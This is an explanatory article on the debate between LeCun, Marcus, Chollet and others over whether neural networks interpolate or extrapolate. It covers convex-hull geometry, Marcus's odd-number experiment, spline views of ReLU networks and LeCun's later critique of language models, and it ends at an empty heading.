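# Tim Scarfe and Yann LeCun on interpolation, extrapolation and neural networks

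## The 2021 quarrel over whether neural networks only interpolate

On 4 January 2022 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released an episode of more than three hours with the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero. They discussed the common criticism that neural networks, the programs behind most modern artificial intelligence, only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between the examples they were trained on. LeCun argued that when an input consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, almost every new input lies outside the region the examples span, so "mere interpolation" is the wrong name for what a working network does. In the show notes, the hosts describe LeCun's view that talk of interpolation is "specious" and write that the discussion "completely changed how we think about neural networks".

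Tim Scarfe hosts Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a long-form technical interview show whose guests have also included the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, LeCun's main opponent in the debate described below. LeCun pioneered convolutional neural networks, the design that made computer vision practical, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2021 he worked at Facebook AI Research and New York University. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives his current post as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Balestriero joined LeCun's group at Facebook as a postdoctoral researcher after working on signal processing. NASA research has used that work, according to MLST's *Prof. YANN LECUN and Dr. RANDALL BALESTRIERO*.

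### Inputs as points in space

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which makes 784 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, these 784 numbers fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions, where distances and averages work as usual. This count, called the ambient dimension, depends on the encoding, so a scan of the same digit with more pixels would raise it. The intrinsic dimension is the fewest numbers needed to describe how the data vary. For example, each point on a circle has two coordinates, but a single angle is enough to identify it, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is one.

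The training data are the points from which the network learns, in the simplest case each paired with its right answer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to those answers. The builders want the network to generalise, meaning to succeed on inputs that were not in the training data. The quarrel was about where those new inputs lie in relation to the old ones, and whether their position helps predict whether the network will succeed on them.

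One definition of interpolation is that a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In a tutorial named after the paper *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Ruis takes four training points at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) lies in the hull because it is the average of the four corners, but (2.5, 2) lies outside. If new points are spread evenly over a larger square that runs from 0 to 3 in each direction, one in nine lands in the hull. With cubes instead of squares, the share drops to one in 27. In ten dimensions it would be one in 59,049, even with 1,024 training points to mark all the corners.

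If a single pixel of a new picture is brighter than that pixel is in every training picture, the new picture is outside the hull, because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. A picture has thousands of pixels, so it has thousands of chances to fall outside the hull this way, and many more because the same holds for any weighted sum of pixels.

### Three meanings of "interpolation"

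*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation using the convex hull of the training inputs. A network interpolates on a new input that lies inside or on the hull, and extrapolates on any other. This definition, the hull sense, depends only on the data, not on the network.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks at Google, uses "interpolation" to mean movement between known examples along a manifold. A manifold is a curved surface, possibly of many dimensions, that looks flat from close up, and Chollet holds that natural data lie on such surfaces inside the much larger space of possible inputs. If twenty training points are placed on a circle, their hull is a polygon with twenty corners. Any new point on the circle lies between two training points along the curve but outside the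 polygon, so it is both manifold interpolation and extrapolation in the hull sense. A point can also be inside the hull but off the manifold. Chollet notes in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, that the pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits is usually not a valid digit, though as an average it is inside the hull by definition.

Statisticians also say that a model interpolates when it passes exactly through every training point. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, warned during the quarrel against confusing this sense with the others. They were easy to confuse because exact fitting was itself an active research topic. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) describes the puzzle that deep networks often do well on new data after fitting noisy data exactly, although textbooks led people to expect that such models would do badly. But an exact fit does not determine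 whether a model will generalise. In an exercise in *Deep Learning with Python*, the reader randomly shuffles the labels of the MNIST digits and trains a network on them. The training error falls, but performance on new digits does not improve, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the images.

### Pinker's recommendation and LeCun's reply

The dispute was several years old when LeCun joined it in this form. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) had divided generalisation into interpolation between known examples and extrapolation beyond them, and had argued that neural networks can only interpolate. Dietterich answered on Twitter that no method extrapolates. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports his argument that what looks like extrapolation from X to Y is interpolation in some representation where X and Y look the same. Mitchell and colleagues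 were not persuaded, and offered Halley's comet as a counterexample. In 1705 Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the comet's return, although he had little data on it and its orbit was twice as long as any Newton had known.

In June 2021 the psychologist Steven Pinker used Twitter to praise Andre Ye's article on the limits of neural networks, *You Don't Understand Neural Networks Until You Understand the Universal Approximation Theorem* (Analytics Vidhya, 2020). The theorem states that a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function to a reasonable accuracy, given enough units and some conditions on how they respond. This guarantee covers only a bounded region, which matters a good deal when the input is a single number. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a network of units with the usual S-shaped response,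 trained to copy numbers within some range, stops copying them well a short way outside it. A natural conclusion is that networks are reliable only between their training examples.

LeCun replied that in high dimension everything is extrapolation. The idea that a fitted curve is reliable among the data points but erratic beyond them comes from problems with one or two input variables. In image problems, nearly every test image lies outside the convex hull of the training data, and networks classify such images well. So if "extrapolation" means going outside that hull, the claim that networks cannot extrapolate is false, even for systems already in daily use at the time.

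When objectors pressed him, LeCun granted that natural data have strong regularities. This concession matters because a function fitted to a million points need not behave sensibly at a new point outside their convex hull, and for arbitrary data it would not. Networks succeed on new photographs because photographs resemble each other in systematic ways and designs such as convolution suit those resemblances. LeCun's geometric argument refutes a bad argument against neural networks, but it doesn't explain why they work or provide a way to tell which inputs they will handle.

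In response to the same criticism, Dietterich said that no method extrapolates and LeCun said that every method does. Both could be right, because Dietterich was talking about the representation inside a model and LeCun about the space of inputs. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) later found that most test samples fell inside the convex hull of the training data once he had reduced a network's last hidden layer to its few intrinsic dimensions. Ruis quotes David Hume's remark that when a dispute stays open for a long time, we may presume that "the disputants affix different ideas to the terms employed".

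### Marcus's odd numbers

Marcus answered in July 2021 with an experiment he had first run in 1997. The task is the identity function, where the output should be the same number as the input. The numbers are in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. Marcus trained the network on a random 10% of the 512 even numbers from 2 to 1024. It learned to copy these and the even numbers he had withheld, but it failed on odd numbers.

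Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, sets out a four-digit version, with typical results for a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network:

| Test input | Correct copy | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The cause is the last binary digit, which is 0 in every even number. During training, the correct value for the last output unit was therefore always 0, and the network learned to output 0 there whatever the other digits were. The weights from the last input unit stayed at their random starting values, because backpropagation, the standard training method, changes a weight in proportion to the signal coming through it, and a unit stuck at 0 sends no signal. At test time, an odd number switches on that unit, whose connections are untrained. Marcus had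 tried adding hidden units and hidden layers, and neither made a difference.

The experiment is a better reply to LeCun than it first appears, because of a fact that Balestriero and colleagues use for another purpose. A binary number is a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as the number has digits, and no corner of a cube is in the hull of the other corners. (An average of zeros and ones is 0 or 1 only if all the numbers in it are the same, so an average that matches a corner in every digit can include only that corner.) The withheld even numbers are therefore outside the hull of the training set, like the odd ones. The network gets the even numbers right and the odd ones wrong, but both count as "extrapolation" in the hull sense. LeCun could take this as confirmation that hull membership does not predict success. Marcus could answer that the difference he cared about was still there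 and only needed another name. He had described what networks do well as "interpolating within a cloud of points that surround those examples", without specifying where the cloud ends. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, a later interview with Hoffmann, he called the result an instance of what people now call distribution shift, where test inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source or pattern than the training data.

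Mitchell and colleagues explain the geometry most clearly. In their version, which uses the numbers 0 to 31 written with five binary digits, the even numbers fill a flat four-dimensional slice of the space, and the odd numbers lie off it in a perpendicular direction. Training on the even numbers gives no information about that direction. Both "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" fit the even numbers perfectly. Many readers ridiculed the task because the data don't determine which rule is right, yet people easily pick the copying rule. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) attributes this to identity being obvious to humans, who can see which input digit belongs with which output digit. A fully connected network has no such correspondence built in.

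In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, a plain linear network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers, and each of four small changes brought it below 0.0001. One change was to use a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about the first four digits carries over to the fifth. Another was to turn the binary digits into one ordinary number before training. On that number line 7 is between 6 and 8, and all the odd numbers up to 29 fall inside the hull of the even ones. The new encoding turned extrapolation into interpolation, much as Dietterich had said a change of encoding could, though the researchers, not the network, chose it. Marcus had already acknowledged in 2018 that convolution, LeCun's own technique, solves one class of such problems, those where an object keeps its identity as it moves. He complained that nobody had a general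 solution, and four fixes designed by people who knew the answer do not provide one.

### Chollet's manifolds

In October 2021, LeCun and his co-authors set out the hull argument in their paper. On October 19, Chollet defended the word "interpolation" in a Twitter thread, giving it his own sense. He argued that people are wrong to take it to mean straight-line averaging in the space of raw inputs.

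His first step was to play down the ambient dimension. Suppose someone prints numbers on sheets of paper and photographs the sheets in colour at 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. With three values per pixel, each photograph is a point in a space of 12 million dimensions. Yet only one number varies from sheet to sheet, so the intrinsic dimension is one. Chollet's manifold hypothesis holds that natural data in general lie on low-dimensional surfaces in a huge space of encodings. *Deep Learning with Python* makes the case with MNIST. There are 256 to the power 784 possible 28-by-28 images, and hardly any of them look like digits. Those that do are connected. A digit that is changed slightly is still the same digit, and a chain of intermediate images links any two digits, each image close to the last and nearly all of them recognisable.

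A neural network computes a smooth function that training gradually fits to the data. At some point, before it starts to memorise single examples, the function roughly follows the surface the data lie on, and the network can then handle a new input by using nearby points on that surface. This works only if the training data sample the surface densely, above all near the boundaries between classes. Chollet concluded in the textbook that a deep learning model should never be expected to do "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples", which gives local generalisation. He credits people's ability to cope with entirely new situations to abstraction and reasoning, which he does not regard as interpolation.

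The method should fail where there is no smooth surface, and Chollet's example was prime numbers. Knowing that 101 and 103 are prime does not reveal whether 105 is, and in fact it is divisible by 5. Being prime does not change gradually along any path through the primes, so a denser sample of known primes would not help with the next one. The requirement of dense sampling also explains Marcus's result, which the hull sense could not. The withheld even numbers differ from the training numbers in digits that had taken both values during training, while the odd numbers differ in a digit that had taken only one, so there were no samples along that direction.

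Real image data may not form the single connected surface that this account assumes. Handwritten digits may morph into each other, but it is hard to think of a series of genuine photographs that leads from a teapot to a giraffe by small steps. If the data instead form separate pieces, perhaps of different dimensions, interpolating between the pieces has no meaning. Even the photographed numbers can change abruptly, since 0.2999 and 0.3000 are close in value but differ in every digit after the point. These problems weaken the strong claim in Chollet's textbook that one can always move from any input to any other without leaving the manifold. They do not affect the claim about local generalisation, which needs only near neighbours on the same piece.

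Nobody can inspect the manifold of natural images to see whether a new photograph lies between old ones. The evidence that a network has interpolated on the manifold is usually that it got the answer right, which makes the claim that networks only interpolate hard to refute. A computer can, however, check whether a new point lies in the hull of the training points. Ruis does this by searching for the weighted average of training points closest to the new point and checking whether any distance remains between the two.

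## The October 2021 paper and what its geometry shows

LeCun and Balestriero wrote the October 2021 paper with Jérôme Pesenti, a colleague at Facebook AI Research. They set out to refute two beliefs: that the best networks succeed because they interpolate correctly between their training data, and that interpolation happens across most tasks and datasets. They checked whether new inputs lay in the convex hull of the training inputs, using artificial data, photographs and the numbers inside trained networks. They reported that in more than about 100 dimensions, with any amount of data that present computers can handle, a new input almost never does. Networks in everyday use were therefore extrapolating in the hull sense, and some of them did better than people. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that extrapolation need not be avoided, and that hull membership does not indicate how well a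 model will generalise.

The evidence supports this last point less directly than it may seem. If every test image lies outside the hull, being outside cannot explain why a network gets one image right and another wrong. But with no test images inside the hull, there is also no way to tell from them how the network would perform there. That comparison needs data with some points inside the hull and some outside, which a critic of the paper later supplied.

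### The dimension that counts

If images lie on a manifold of few dimensions, as Chollet argues, the training images might surround a new one however many pixels each has. Balestriero and colleagues tested this objection with artificial data whose dimensions they could set. In each trial they drew some training points and one new point, and checked whether the new point fell in the training points' hull. They ran 500,000 trials for each setting.

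They began with Gaussian data, which cluster round a centre and thin out evenly in all directions. The number of training points needed for a given chance of interpolation grew exponentially with the dimension. Ruis, who reproduced the test, found that a 50% chance takes about 10 points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven, so each added dimension nearly doubles the number. Next they used data on a single curve that runs round the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. One number fixes a position on the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1, but the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the space around it. Finally, they confined Gaussian data to a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space. Adding dimensions to the larger space then didn't change the number of points needed.

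The important quantity is the hull dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) that contains all the data. A straight wire has a hull dimension of 1. Bending it into a corkscrew raises the hull dimension to 3, because no flat plane can contain it, even though a single number still gives the position along the wire. Ruis found the same pattern with a different curve, drawn smoothly through random points, but ran only 100 trials per setting because the check was slow.

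The paper's abstract applies the claim to "any high-dimensional (>100) dataset", which is too broad if it refers to the ambient dimension. By the paper's own test, data with a thousand coordinates are as easy to surround as four-dimensional data if they lie in a flat four-dimensional slice. Whether the claim holds for photographs therefore depends on how they are spread out, which only a test on photographs can show.

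### Photographs and learned features

For that test, Balestriero and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (over a million larger ones). They described each image with a growing number of pixel values, up to 147. In one series they cut a patch from the centre, and in another they blurred the whole image and kept fewer pixels. In both, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially with the number of values. 147 values are only 19% of an MNIST digit, 5% of a CIFAR photograph and less than 1% of an ImageNet one, but the share cannot rise as the patch grows. An average of training images that matches a new image everywhere also matches it on the patch, so an image outside the hull on the patch is also outside it as a whole.

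A defender of interpolation could reply that a network interpolates among its own features, not among pixels. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, from which the last layer computes the answer. Balestriero and colleagues computed embeddings of 512 numbers with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers at random. These are the shares of test images that fell inside the hull:

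| Test images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 features, the shares of test images inside the hull can only be lower, for the same reason as with patches. The 14% for MNIST is uncertain by plus or minus 12 points, but it is an exception to the paper's remark that interpolation cannot be achieved even with 30 features. Training did not consistently bring test images inside the hull. With a random linear mixture of the pixels in place of the network, 22% of ImageNet images were inside the hull on 30 features, compared with 1% for the trained network. For MNIST, no images were inside with the random mixture.

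However, what a network has learned can be described more briefly than with 30 features picked at random. Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a shorter description with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. He applied it to the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve a classifier's accuracy, and he found that most test images were inside the hull when described this way. An autoencoder can flatten a curved surface, which no selection of existing features can do. By contrast, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull in the 64 features that a similar network computes shortly before its answer. So whether a network interpolates in the hull sense depends on how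 one describes its inner layer, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one description.

Bonnasse-Gahot also compared how classifiers did on images inside and outside the hull, which the paper had not done. With 16 numbers in the middle layer, about half the test images were inside the hull. The classifiers did better on images close to a training image, whether inside the hull or not. Once he took distance into account, hull membership did not reliably predict success. (With some measures of distance, this pattern did not hold for the plainest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.) He presented the result as evidence that networks do interpolate, in the sense of Chollet's local generalisation. It is also better evidence for the paper's conclusion about the hull than anything in the paper, because he had images both inside and outside the hull to compare.

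Plots are a poor way to judge whether a point lies inside the hull of others. Balestriero and colleagues took all the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the rest, and drew them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. In every plot, many corners appeared to lie among the others. Reducing the dimensions while preserving distances doesn't help either. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that N points fit, with nearly unchanged distances, into a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of N. But if interpolation requires N to grow exponentially with the dimension, that logarithm is proportional to the dimension, and the lemma then requires more dimensions than the data already has.

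### How many points interpolation requires

Balestriero and colleagues also give a theorem on the number of training points needed, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988). In the theorem, N training points and one new point are drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that the new point is in the training points' convex hull is said to tend to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. The theorem is wrong, and so is the one in an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Ruis, which gives the same threshold for Gaussian data.

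In seven dimensions, the formula gives fewer than two points, but a hull needs at least eight to have any volume, and the Gaussian simulations needed about 250 for an even chance. The theorem is about limits, so these seven-dimensional results don't disprove it, but a short proof shows that it fails in high dimensions.

Suppose the ball has radius 1 and its centre at the origin. If the new point x is in the hull, it is a weighted average of training points. The dot product of x with itself (multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results) is |x|^2, the squared distance of x from the centre. It is also a weighted average of the products x·p, one for each training point p. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so x·p is at least |x|^2 for at least one training point p. That is true exactly when x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to p. Each smaller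 ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it takes up at most 1/2^d of the volume. Together, the N smaller balls take up at most N/2^d of the volume, so the chance that x is in the hull is at most N/2^d.

With 100 dimensions and a million training points, the chance is at most about 8 × 10^-25. The proof requires only the new point to be random, so this bound holds for any arrangement of the training points within the ball. The theorem's threshold for 100 dimensions is near 10^13 points, but even with that many the chance is below 10^-17.

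The formula applies to a different question, which Bárány and Füredi studied, of whether every one of the N points lies outside the hull of the others. By the bound just given, each point has a chance of at most N/2^d of lying in the hull of the others, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most N^2/2^d. This remains small until N approaches 2^(d/2). The birthday problem is similar. Among 23 people, a shared birthday is more likely than not, but it takes 253 people before one of them probably shares a given newcomer's birthday.

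Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the right threshold for a new point in a ball. As the dimension d grows, the chance of interpolation approaches e^(-c) when the number of points N is about (d/2c)^(d/2). An even chance in 100 dimensions requires more than 10^90 points. This correction strengthens the October 2021 paper's conclusion, because a very large dataset could conceivably hold 10^13 examples, but 10^90 is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

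A similar proof works for the Gaussian data of the earlier version. For a given x, the chance that x·p reaches |x|^2 is at most half of e^(-|x|^2/2), and averaging this over all x gives a bound of N/2^(d/2+1) on the chance of interpolation. At the supposed threshold in 100 dimensions, that chance is at most half a percent, and it shrinks as d grows.

A cube is easier to fill than a ball. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid proved that the hull of randomly chosen corners of a cube in d dimensions goes from covering almost none of the cube to almost all of it when the number of corners passes about 1.213^d. In 100 dimensions, that is only about 240 million corners, and a real dataset could be that large. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, it is more than 10^65. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension for the cube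 and faster than exponentially for the ball, but there is no universal cut-off at 100 dimensions. Since photographs fill neither a ball nor a cube, the October 2021 paper's claim about them rests on the pixel tests.

### How far outside the hull

The hull test shows only whether a point is outside the hull, not how far outside it is. On a circle with training points at 40 and 50 degrees, a new point at 45 degrees counts as extrapolation, but it is outside the hull by only 0.4% of the radius. With a training point at every degree, a new point between them is outside by at most 0.004% of the radius and still counts as extrapolation. For most purposes, filling in a point between two such close neighbours is interpolation.

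The circle is a better model of high-dimensional data than it looks. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius, so points spread evenly through the ball are nearly all close to its surface. More than a year before the paper by Balestriero and colleagues, Krueger and colleagues (2020) used this reasoning and the same picture of a circle in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They defined interpolation and extrapolation by the convex hull and wrote that for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalisation requires extrapolation, even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. They cited a 2009 statistics textbook by Hastie and colleagues. An established point therefore supported LeCun's side of the argument, although the 2021 paper cites neither work.

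Yousefzadeh's study, which appeared nine months before the paper and is also missing from its references, measured how far the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are from the hull of the training images. All of them were outside it. The furthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's greatest width of 13,621. Two CIFAR-10 training images are on average 4,838 units apart. For random points, the distances to the hull would have been much larger. But the gap was more than noise, because the smallest change that would bring a test image to the hull altered the object in the picture, not just the background. The nearest point of the hull was typically a blend of a few training images, 26 in one example.

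In a later paper, *Over-parameterization* (2022), Yousefzadeh calls the extent of this extrapolation "significant yet limited". He distinguishes moderate steps beyond the hull, within the scope of what the model has learned, from steps outside that scope. The hull definition counts both as extrapolation. A network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat, even if it classifies new photographs of cats correctly.

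Yousefzadeh also asked what determines a network's answers outside the hull. A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each answer. If it has only just enough adjustable numbers to divide the hull correctly, its dividing lines can continue outside in only one way. A larger model can keep the same lines inside the hull and continue them in many different ways. It therefore has the capacity to classify new images correctly, but fitting the training data does not ensure that it learns the correct continuation. That depends on how the network is built and trained. This may partly explain why networks far larger than their training data seem to require can do well on new inputs.

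### Even and odd numbers again

Measuring distance improves on the hull test, but neither explains why Marcus's network copied the withheld even numbers and failed on the odd ones. An odd number can be as close to a training number as any withheld even number. For example, 0111 and 0100 each differ from 0110 by one digit, but a network trained on 0110 will usually copy 0100 correctly and get 0111 wrong.

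The flat space that defines the paper's hull dimension does separate the two groups, since it contains the withheld even numbers but not the odd ones. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* calls generalising into a new dimension in this way "hyperpolation". The distinction is useful but is not a general test of success. Some pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are blank in every training digit, so a faint speck there takes a new digit out of the training set's flat space. A classifier will usually recognise the digit anyway, because one stray pixel contributes little to its answer, whereas in Marcus's task the binary digit that never varied in training is part of the answer.

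Marcus can therefore reply to LeCun that success on ordinary test images, even though they are outside the hull, does not show how a network will handle inputs that vary in a way the training data never did. The paper is consistent with that reply, and ends by calling for geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that do track generalisation.

The encoding of an input can make the hull sense a misleading guide to where a network will succeed. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network that received a plain number x had large errors beyond the range of its training data, while an identical network that received sin x and cos x had a relative error below 1% there. Sin x and cos x are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so if the training data go all the way round, a larger x lands between training points. Yet in the hull sense,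 almost every new x is extrapolation with the circle encoding, whereas any new x within the training range is interpolation with the plain number.

Researchers still use the words in both ways. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* describes networks as "exceptional interpolators" that struggle outside their training distribution. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026), published three months later, takes it as known that most test points in high dimensions lie outside the hull. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, come closer to the kind of account the 2021 paper asked for. They start from the smoothness of the function that the network has to learn, and derive how quickly the error shrinks on test data outside the training region and how far extrapolation can extend. If the function becomes smoother in each successive coordinate, extrapolation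 remains reliable over larger and larger regions, which they call a "blessing of high dimensionality". These guarantees are for very smooth functions, so they do not cover abrupt properties such as whether a number is prime.

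## The January 2022 episode and the debate about language models since

The January 2022 episode opens with just over 48 minutes of introductions. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's timestamps, 16 of those minutes are on "linearisation" in neural networks, 19 on interpolation and about half a minute on the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. The interview with LeCun then lasts 52 minutes, and Balestriero's takes up the rest, well over an hour. Linearisation, the subject of Balestriero's earlier research, describes what a network does with an input unlike its training data, something the hull argument does not do.

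### Networks as straight pieces joined together

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Each unit in the first layer splits the space of inputs along a flat boundary, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. Later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones. Together the boundaries cut the space into regions. Within a region the same units are on, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Functions made of simple pieces joined together are called splines, and Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk worked out this view of networks in 2018. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, who used it to study what networks have learned, note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. Neighboring regions differ in the state of a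 single unit, so their formulas are usually similar.

A network with one input and two units shows what happens far from the data. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

| Input | Units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | neither | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | the first | x |
| x above 1 | both | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x |

The output rises to 1, returns to 0 at x = 2 and then keeps falling, reaching −8 at x = 10 and −998 at x = 1,000. If the true function is a single bump that stays at 0 beyond x = 2, and all the training points lie between 0 and 2, the network fits every point exactly, but its error beyond 2 grows without limit.

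Adding a third unit, ReLU(x − 2), would cancel the slope and hold the output at 0. But that unit is off at every training point, so it gets no training signal, just as Marcus's network got none from the binary digit that was always 0. Networks with and without the third unit fit the data equally well, and their starting values determine their output beyond the data.

The same thing happens with more inputs. The regions are convex, so a straight line through the input space never re-enters a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there, and from then on the output changes at a constant rate. A ReLU network therefore can't follow a wave or a parabola indefinitely. In a classifier, the score for each possible answer ends up changing at its own constant rate. The probability the network assigns to the answer whose score grows fastest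 then approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data.

Real inputs rarely go that far. A pixel has a maximum brightness, so a new photograph can only be a limited distance from the old ones, and a formula learned nearby may still be accurate there. Its accuracy depends on the function being learned. In one experiment by Adcock and colleagues, a network learned to calculate the weight of an aircraft wing from its design. With more training data, its error on designs well outside the training range kept falling, though more slowly than its error on designs within that range.

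Spline theory is more informative than the hull test because it describes the network as well as the data, but it doesn't determine which continuation beyond the data is right. Later guests on Machine Learning Street Talk returned to this problem. The notes for *#69 DR. THOMAS LUX* include the claim that networks extrapolate only when their designers give them explicit assumptions to do it with, such as convolution for objects that change position. In another episode, Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, complained that a standard network copies a spiral with many short straight lines and has no concept of spiralling. Enough short lines can match the drawn part of a spiral to any desired accuracy, but beyond that part the last line continues straight. The episode's notes list Balestriero's spline paper and the 2022 episode among the references.

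Balestriero returned to the show for *Want to Understand Neural Networks?* in February 2025. By then he was applying this kind of geometry to LLMs, for example to detect toxic text. Transformers multiply numbers computed from different parts of the input by each other, so an LLM as a whole is not a set of linear pieces. The spline picture therefore applies only to some of its components, and the example above does not show how an LLM will answer an unusual question.

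### Every new prompt is outside the hull

The hull argument also applies to text, but there it is nearly trivial. An LLM processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The simplest encoding gives each position in the text one number for every token on the list, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. Each text is a corner of a many-dimensional cube, like Marcus's binary numbers, and no corner is in the hull of the others.

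Any prompt that does not appear word for word in the training data is therefore outside the hull. A familiar riddle with one name changed counts as extrapolation, and so does a request for a proof that no mathematician has found. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of learned numbers, and a new text represented this way may be inside or outside the hull, as with the image features. LeCun's argument thus means that "it only interpolates" can't be used to prove that LLMs are incapable of something, but it gives no reason to expect them to cope with a new kind of problem.

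LeCun himself never drew that conclusion. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from the same period as the MLST episode, Fridman asked him about a related criticism, that a system trained to fill in missing words is doing "just statistics". LeCun called such discussions "kind of pointless" and said that intelligence may itself be a particular kind of statistics. But he also said that the most intelligent systems had less common sense than a house cat. He thought they lacked a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. A person driving beside a cliff knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards the edge would end badly. A machine with no such model, learning only by trial and error, would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

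### LeCun's case against language models

His objections in 2026 are largely the same. He lists three in LeCun and Manyika, a published interview.

The first is about sensory data. LeCun told his interviewer, James Manyika, that an LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody can list the possible next frames of a video, and much of the detail in them is unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the input into an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details, and makes its predictions in terms of that description. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. The main difficulty in training such a system is collapse, where the network gives every input the same description, which makes prediction easy but useless.

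His second objection is about planning. A system with a world model can search for a series of actions that leads to a chosen goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. LeCun holds that a pure LLM does no such search. He grants that in some systems an LLM produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, but he does not count these as pure LLMs. His objection therefore need not apply to a product that combines an LLM with search or a proof checker.

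LeCun also argues that people can train a model on common questions but never on every possible question, and that it produces nonsense on some of the rest. This view is close to Marcus's. It is also consistent with LeCun's argument about the hull, because a prompt can be outside the hull and still resemble the training data. But the objection requires a measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is, and being outside the hull is not such a measure.

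LeCun has been blunter in public. He called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that except in mathematics and software development, current AI replays knowledge that humanity has already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

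Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports one explanation from the same event for the exception for mathematics and software, which is that LLMs do well where sequences are predictable. That hardly fits a proof of an open conjecture, which nobody has been able to predict. LeCun gave Manyika a better reason, that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can test its own attempts. Suppose a model gets some step right once in a hundred independent attempts. In 459 attempts, it has a 99% chance of getting the step right at least once, and a perfect checker will identify the correct attempt. Without a checker, nobody knows which attempt to keep. A model that is unreliable on unfamiliar problems can therefore still solve them if checking takes little time and computation.

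### The Riemann hypothesis

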